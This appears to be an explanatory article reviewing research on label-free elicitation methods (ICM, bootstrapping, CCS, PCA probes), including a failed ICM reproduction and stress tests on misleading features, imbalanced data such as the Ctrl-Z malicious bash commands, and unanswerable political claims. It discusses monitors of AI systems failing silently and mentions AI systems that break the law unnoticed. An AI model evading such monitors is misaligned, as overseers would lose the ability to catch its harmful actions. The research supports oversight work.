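A few-shot prompt shows the model some labelled examples before the claim it has to judge. For their simplest baseline, Shrivastava and colleagues randomly labelled half of these examples "True" and half "False". These labels don't indicate which claims are correct, but the examples still show the model the task and how to answer.

On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a point of that with golden (correctly labelled) examples. Four randomly labelled examples added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Correct labels still mattered on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61 per cent with random labels but reached about 68 per cent with 16 golden examples. On the author-gender task, the model did clearly worse with randomly labelled examples than with none.

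Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions:

1. The model labels a random subset of the training claims without any examples.
2. Eight of these claims, four predicted true and four predicted false, become the examples in a new prompt, which the model uses to label another subset.
3. A larger number of the new predictions, 32 or 128, become the examples for the next round.

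On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the accuracy with golden examples. On the gender task, one round was enough to reach that level, while accuracy on GSM8K improved little until the second round. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points.

The researchers also tried keeping only the most confident predictions, on the theory that ICM works by labelling easy questions before hard ones. This helped on TruthfulQA in the first round, but after two rounds it was little better than ordinary bootstrapping.

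The third technique, enforced consistency, changes labels that contradict each other. For GSM8K, the researchers find the solution that the model considers most likely to be correct, mark every solution with the same final answer as true, and mark the rest false. The truth score in this invented example is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False":

| Final answer | Truth score | Label on its own | Consistent label |
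|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.5 | False | True |
| 12 | 1.2 | True | True |
| 15 | 0.8 | True | False |
| 20 | −1.0 | False | False |

If no solution scores above zero, the rule marks them all false. It can also spread an error. If 15 were the right answer here, the rule would make two correct labels wrong by accepting the first solution and rejecting the third.

For Alpaca, the rule compares the scores of two opposed claims. Suppose the model gives "A is better" a score of 1.5 and "B is better" a score of 0.9. Judged separately, both claims would count as true. Comparing the scores picks A and cancels any general bias toward the word "True". A base model that appears to perform at chance on single claims may therefore still be able to identify the better response.

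### How much of the gap they closed

Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much of the gap between an untrained model and one given golden labels each method closed. If accuracy is 50 per cent without examples and 70 per cent with golden ones, a method that reaches 66 per cent closes 80 per cent of the gap. They used the labels as examples in a prompt and for fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning runs, the model labelled 512 claims, trained on those labels, then labelled the next 512 with its updated parameters. The ranges cover the different datasets.

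| Method | Gap closed by prompting (%) | Gap closed by fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot | 53–93 | 62–96 |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100 | 91–99 |

On Alpaca and GSM8K, an even simpler method almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels. The model labelled the claims without examples, then the researchers made the labels consistent and trained the model on them.

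These results cast doubt on the need for ICM's elaborate search. They also suggest that matching a few thousand golden labels on these datasets is easier than it first appeared. They don't show that coherence is unimportant, because bootstrapping chooses each new label based on earlier ones. This often makes the labels more predictable from one another, although the method doesn't measure this.

The comparison with ICM is imperfect. The leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule could have helped both ICM and the consistent baselines, and it may also have helped ICM's search in another way. When several wrong answers to one question contradict each other, marking them all true produces an implausible prompt, so the labels are easier to predict if they are all false, even if the model doesn't know the right answer.

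A small formatting error may have hurt ICM. The prompts in its published code ended with a space, but Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word. After "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but if the prompt ends with an extra space, it tends to continue with a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy more. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper, so only the baselines used the corrected prompt.

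### Larger training sets

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the accuracy of fine-tuning on golden labels rose by roughly 10 points. Most of the label-free baselines didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 per cent within one or two passes through the data. Majority-vote training had also become less stable on larger training sets in experiments by He and colleagues.

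Generating all the labels once, before fine-tuning, prevented the collapse. But the larger dataset still gave no benefit when the labels came from random few-shot prompts or from bootstrapping with enforced consistency. The researchers argue that a large fine-tuning run teaches the model something new, whereas these methods only elicit knowledge already in the model. This is plausible, since a model's own labels can't reveal mistakes that it makes consistently.

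ICM might behave differently, but nobody ran it on 30,000 examples. More unlabelled data can help it, at least up to a few thousand examples. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled comparisons from 512 to 5,000, using the fine-tuning version of ICM, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63 to 69 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 74 to 79 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

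### Trying to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the official ICM code on Alpaca and author gender. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On gender, it reached about 65 per cent, then slowly fell to about 60. The ICM researchers confirmed that they had used the same settings, and other researchers reported similar problems.

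Without ground-truth labels to show when accuracy peaked in the Alpaca search, a user would have ended up with labels no more accurate than random guessing.

Further attempts were difficult because ICM needs so much computation. It rescores the whole set at each step, so labelling $n$ examples takes at least about $n^2/2$ predictions, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 2.1 million for 2,048. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four H200s, high-end Nvidia AI chips. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes, and shorter prompts took a few minutes.

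The ICM researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The January 2026 revision of their paper doesn't mention the failed reproduction, though it still reports that one of the researchers replicated the results with separate code. Fabien Roger of Anthropic is an author of both the critique and the revised ICM paper.

The revision's variant of ICM for larger datasets avoids the quadratic growth in computation. It closely resembles bootstrapping with enforced consistency, except that it fine-tunes the model instead of putting examples in a prompt. The results with Claude 4 Sonnet are therefore compatible with Shrivastava and colleagues' conclusion that bootstrapping and consistency account for most of the performance.

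### An independent test on moral judgements

Researchers outside Anthropic had more success with ICM on other tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used it to label moral judgements with two Llama models, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate with every model, although the smaller Llama had started only slightly above chance. ICM also beat chat versions of the same models, even when the chat models had many human-labelled examples in their prompts.

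The researchers then turned to ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several kinds of moral reasoning. The table gives accuracy without examples and with ICM:

| Type of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 → 86 | 67 → 96 |
| Utilitarianism (which outcome is more pleasant) | 52 → 60 | 49 → 60 |

Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 76 to 82 per cent on the utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to weigh consequences for several people, but the example they print only requires judging which of two accounts of playing with a younger brother is more pleasant. The model may just be poor at distinguishing such fine differences, in which case making its labels coherent would help little.

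Fine-tuning on ICM's labels usually came close to fine-tuning on human labels, and sometimes did better. According to the paper, however, the human labels were used to fine-tune chat models and ICM's labels to fine-tune base models, so the labels were not the only difference. The study also included no random few-shot or bootstrapping baselines, so it shows that ICM can work on new tasks but not that its search is necessary.

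A third experiment tested social bias with 8,094 statements, made by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups. The average error rate was 12.0 per cent for base models, 9.9 for chat models and 4.1 with ICM. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms each right, so a method that marked every statement "True" would make no errors. Mutual predictability favours identical labels, which could partly explain ICM's lower error rate.

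These moral judgements also suit ICM. The ETHICS dataset excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so the remaining answers reflect a strong consensus that a base model has probably read many times. The results are much weaker evidence of how ICM would perform on moral questions where most people are wrong or divided.

### Features that are easier to find than truth

Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they ran their experiments under ideal conditions. The training sets contained roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, no feature was more salient than the truth, and every claim had an objective answer. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets that broke each of these conditions in turn.

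They tested prompts with no examples, random few-shot prompts and bootstrapping, along with CCS and PCA, the two methods that look for truth in a model's activations. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe with labels on an easy task in the hope that it will work on a harder one. Here the easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger.

In the experiments on salience, each GSM8K question came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. In one version, the feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with that solution's answer. In others, it was extra punctuation or a different grammatical tense in the solution.

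| Added feature | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | More than 10 points for most methods |
| Extra punctuation | Less than 5 points for most methods |
| Changed tense | Less than 2 points for most methods |

The professor's opinion hurt performance the most, even though it was right only half the time. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that the stated opinion of a character called Alice could distract CCS. These experiments show the same problem in prompting and in probes trained on easy labels. *Cluster-norm*, which normalises activations within groups of similar examples to reduce such distractions, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

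The other two datasets had natural distractions. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. The researchers made sure that the two labels were uncorrelated, then used prompts that asked about one or the other. Every method's answers followed political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than correctness.

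The answers tracked political leaning, so a user who asked for facts would have received a fairly consistent set of political classifications instead. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether many of these statements are correct, but that gap alone would produce answers unrelated to either correctness or leaning.

With comments from a news site, the competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the task was to find sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. No method avoided picking up the competing feature on both datasets.

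### Training sets with few bad examples

People often want to find something rare, such as one harmful action among many harmless ones. CCS should struggle with such data because of how it normalises activations. Suppose that a claim's truth is a single number in the activations, 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and that a fraction $q$ of the training claims are correct. The "Yes" statements then have an average of $2q-1$. After subtracting this average, the variance that truth contributes is

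$$4q(1-q).$$

If correct claims are coded as +1 and incorrect claims as −1, the variance of this label is 1 when a dataset has equal numbers of each. It drops to about 0.04 when 99 per cent of the claims are correct, and to zero when all of them are. A method such as PCA, which looks for the direction with the most variance, would probably find something other than correctness in such one-sided data.

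The formula gives the same result for a training set in which every claim is wrong. On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when all were incorrect. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation for the probe to find.

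The researchers also used a more realistic dataset called Ctrl-Z, which contains safe and malicious sequences of bash commands. They trained on sets that were 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe, then measured each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

With 99 or 100 per cent safe examples, no method that learned from the unlabelled sequences scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe trained only on the labelled number comparisons, so the imbalance didn't affect it, and it scored 0.87 with the larger Llama. With the smaller Llama it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach on balanced data.

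Even with balanced data, the unsupervised methods did badly on Ctrl-Z, which Canavan and colleagues think was because they picked up on irrelevant features such as answer length. In addition, a weaker language model had written at least one step in 58 per cent of the dataset's safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore use writing style as well as harm to tell them apart, so the scores may not show exactly how well it recognised malicious behaviour.

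### Questions without an answer

A method that labels every claim true or false has no obvious way to handle a claim that is neither. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what society ought to do. Part of the task was to tell the two apart. Ideally, correct solutions would score high, incorrect ones would score low, and political claims would fall in between.

To measure this, they defined relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores for mathematics, $P$ the scores for political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages. Then

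$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

These invented cases show how it behaves:

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half 2, half −2 | All 0 | 1.00 |
| Half 2, half −2 | Half 1, half −1 | 0.80 |
| Half 2, half −2 | Half 2, half −2 | 0.50 |
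| Half 1, half −1 | All 4 | 0.11 |

In the last case, the method has mostly learned to tell politics from mathematics.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a result below 0.6 means that the political scores are spread at least 82 per cent as widely as the mathematical ones. In other words, the methods were about as confident on contested political norms as on arithmetic.

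CCS failed by separating the examples according to the dataset they came from. Bootstrapping judged the mathematics well but ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. Each round of bootstrapping uses the previous round's labels as examples, so a slight initial preference for liberal answers could easily have grown into a fixed rule. A user who saw only the final labels might mistake that rule for something the model knew.

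The researchers acknowledge that the CCS result is partly an artefact of combining two very different datasets. A mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions on the same subject would be a better test. The bootstrapping result is harder to dismiss, because the method treated political claims as ordinary factual ones.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, reasoning that if the most salient feature isn't the truth, one of the next most salient might be. The probes' directions were either random or found by PCA. In the version without labels, they added probes one at a time. They gave a probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and otherwise a weight of −1, which reversed its answers.

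This procedure stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it can't identify which ones track the truth. If most of the probes respond partly to political leaning, their consensus will too. Majority voting among a model's answers has the same weakness.

The other remedy was to add easy examples with known labels. In one version, a single probe trained on the CCS loss for the hard examples and on the correct labels for the easy ones. In another, the easy examples determined each probe's weight in an ensemble, which was proportional to

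$$e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1}.$$

A probe that scored 0.9 on the number comparisons would get about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5. Favouring probes that do well on easy questions helps only if those probes also detect truth on hard ones. A probe that responds to numerical size, for example, could score well on the comparisons but be useless for political statements.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across all the datasets. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked factual correctness on LIAR, but on the news comments they still tracked toxicity instead. Adding easy labels also gives up the aim of training without labels, although for many tasks a few hundred easy ones would take little effort to collect.

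### How far the results apply to ICM

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that bootstrapping produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They tested only Llama 3.1 models, did not test any methods that fine-tune the model, and had the models answer without reasoning first. A model that reasoned first might be less influenced by the professor.

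ICM's score gives no reason to expect it to do better. Suppose the model predicts each label with probability 0.95 when the labels follow political leaning and 0.80 when they follow factual correctness, and neither set of labels contains a contradiction. With $\alpha = 50$, each label contributes about −2.6 to the score in the political set and −11.2 in the factual one, so a search that maximises the score would choose the political labels. Running ICM on LIAR would show whether real models assign such probabilities.

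In other respects the tests favoured the unsupervised methods. The researchers used golden labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", and chose the layer on which CCS performed best on ordinary GSM8K, whereas someone without labels would have to guess at both.

Canavan and colleagues suggest using a rough classifier to balance the training set before applying an unsupervised method. This simple step might help with some of the problems, but the classifier could itself follow a salient feature other than truth, and the set would then be balanced on that feature instead.

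### Failures that nobody notices

The researchers found all these failures by comparing predictions with golden labels, which don't exist for the tasks where label-free methods would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If a method followed the wrong feature on such a task, the error could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

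The training signal might not reveal the problem, because labels that follow political leaning can be confident, free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. A good result on GSM8K would do little to rule it out, since the same method can work well there and fail when a more salient feature is present.

Checking a random sample by hand works only if someone can recognise the right answer, and even then it can miss rare cases. If 1 per cent of the examples are malicious, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. An auditor could find no errors in a sample with no malicious examples even if the method never detected anything malicious.

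Some checks don't need labels. For instance, moving the professor's support from one solution to the other shouldn't change which solution a method picks. If it often does, the method is unreliable. But such a test can only rule out features that somebody has thought of, and people may not recognise the features that matter on tasks beyond their own abilities.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that includes the difficulties expected in real use. Developers might then add just enough training data to pass the latest stress test, as one reader worried in the online discussion of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues. The reply was that a method should also work on new tests built by other people, and shouldn't depend on a difference between the benchmark and reality. Canavan and colleagues similarly warn that a method could pass on all of their own datasets and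 still fail on a difficulty that nobody had foreseen.
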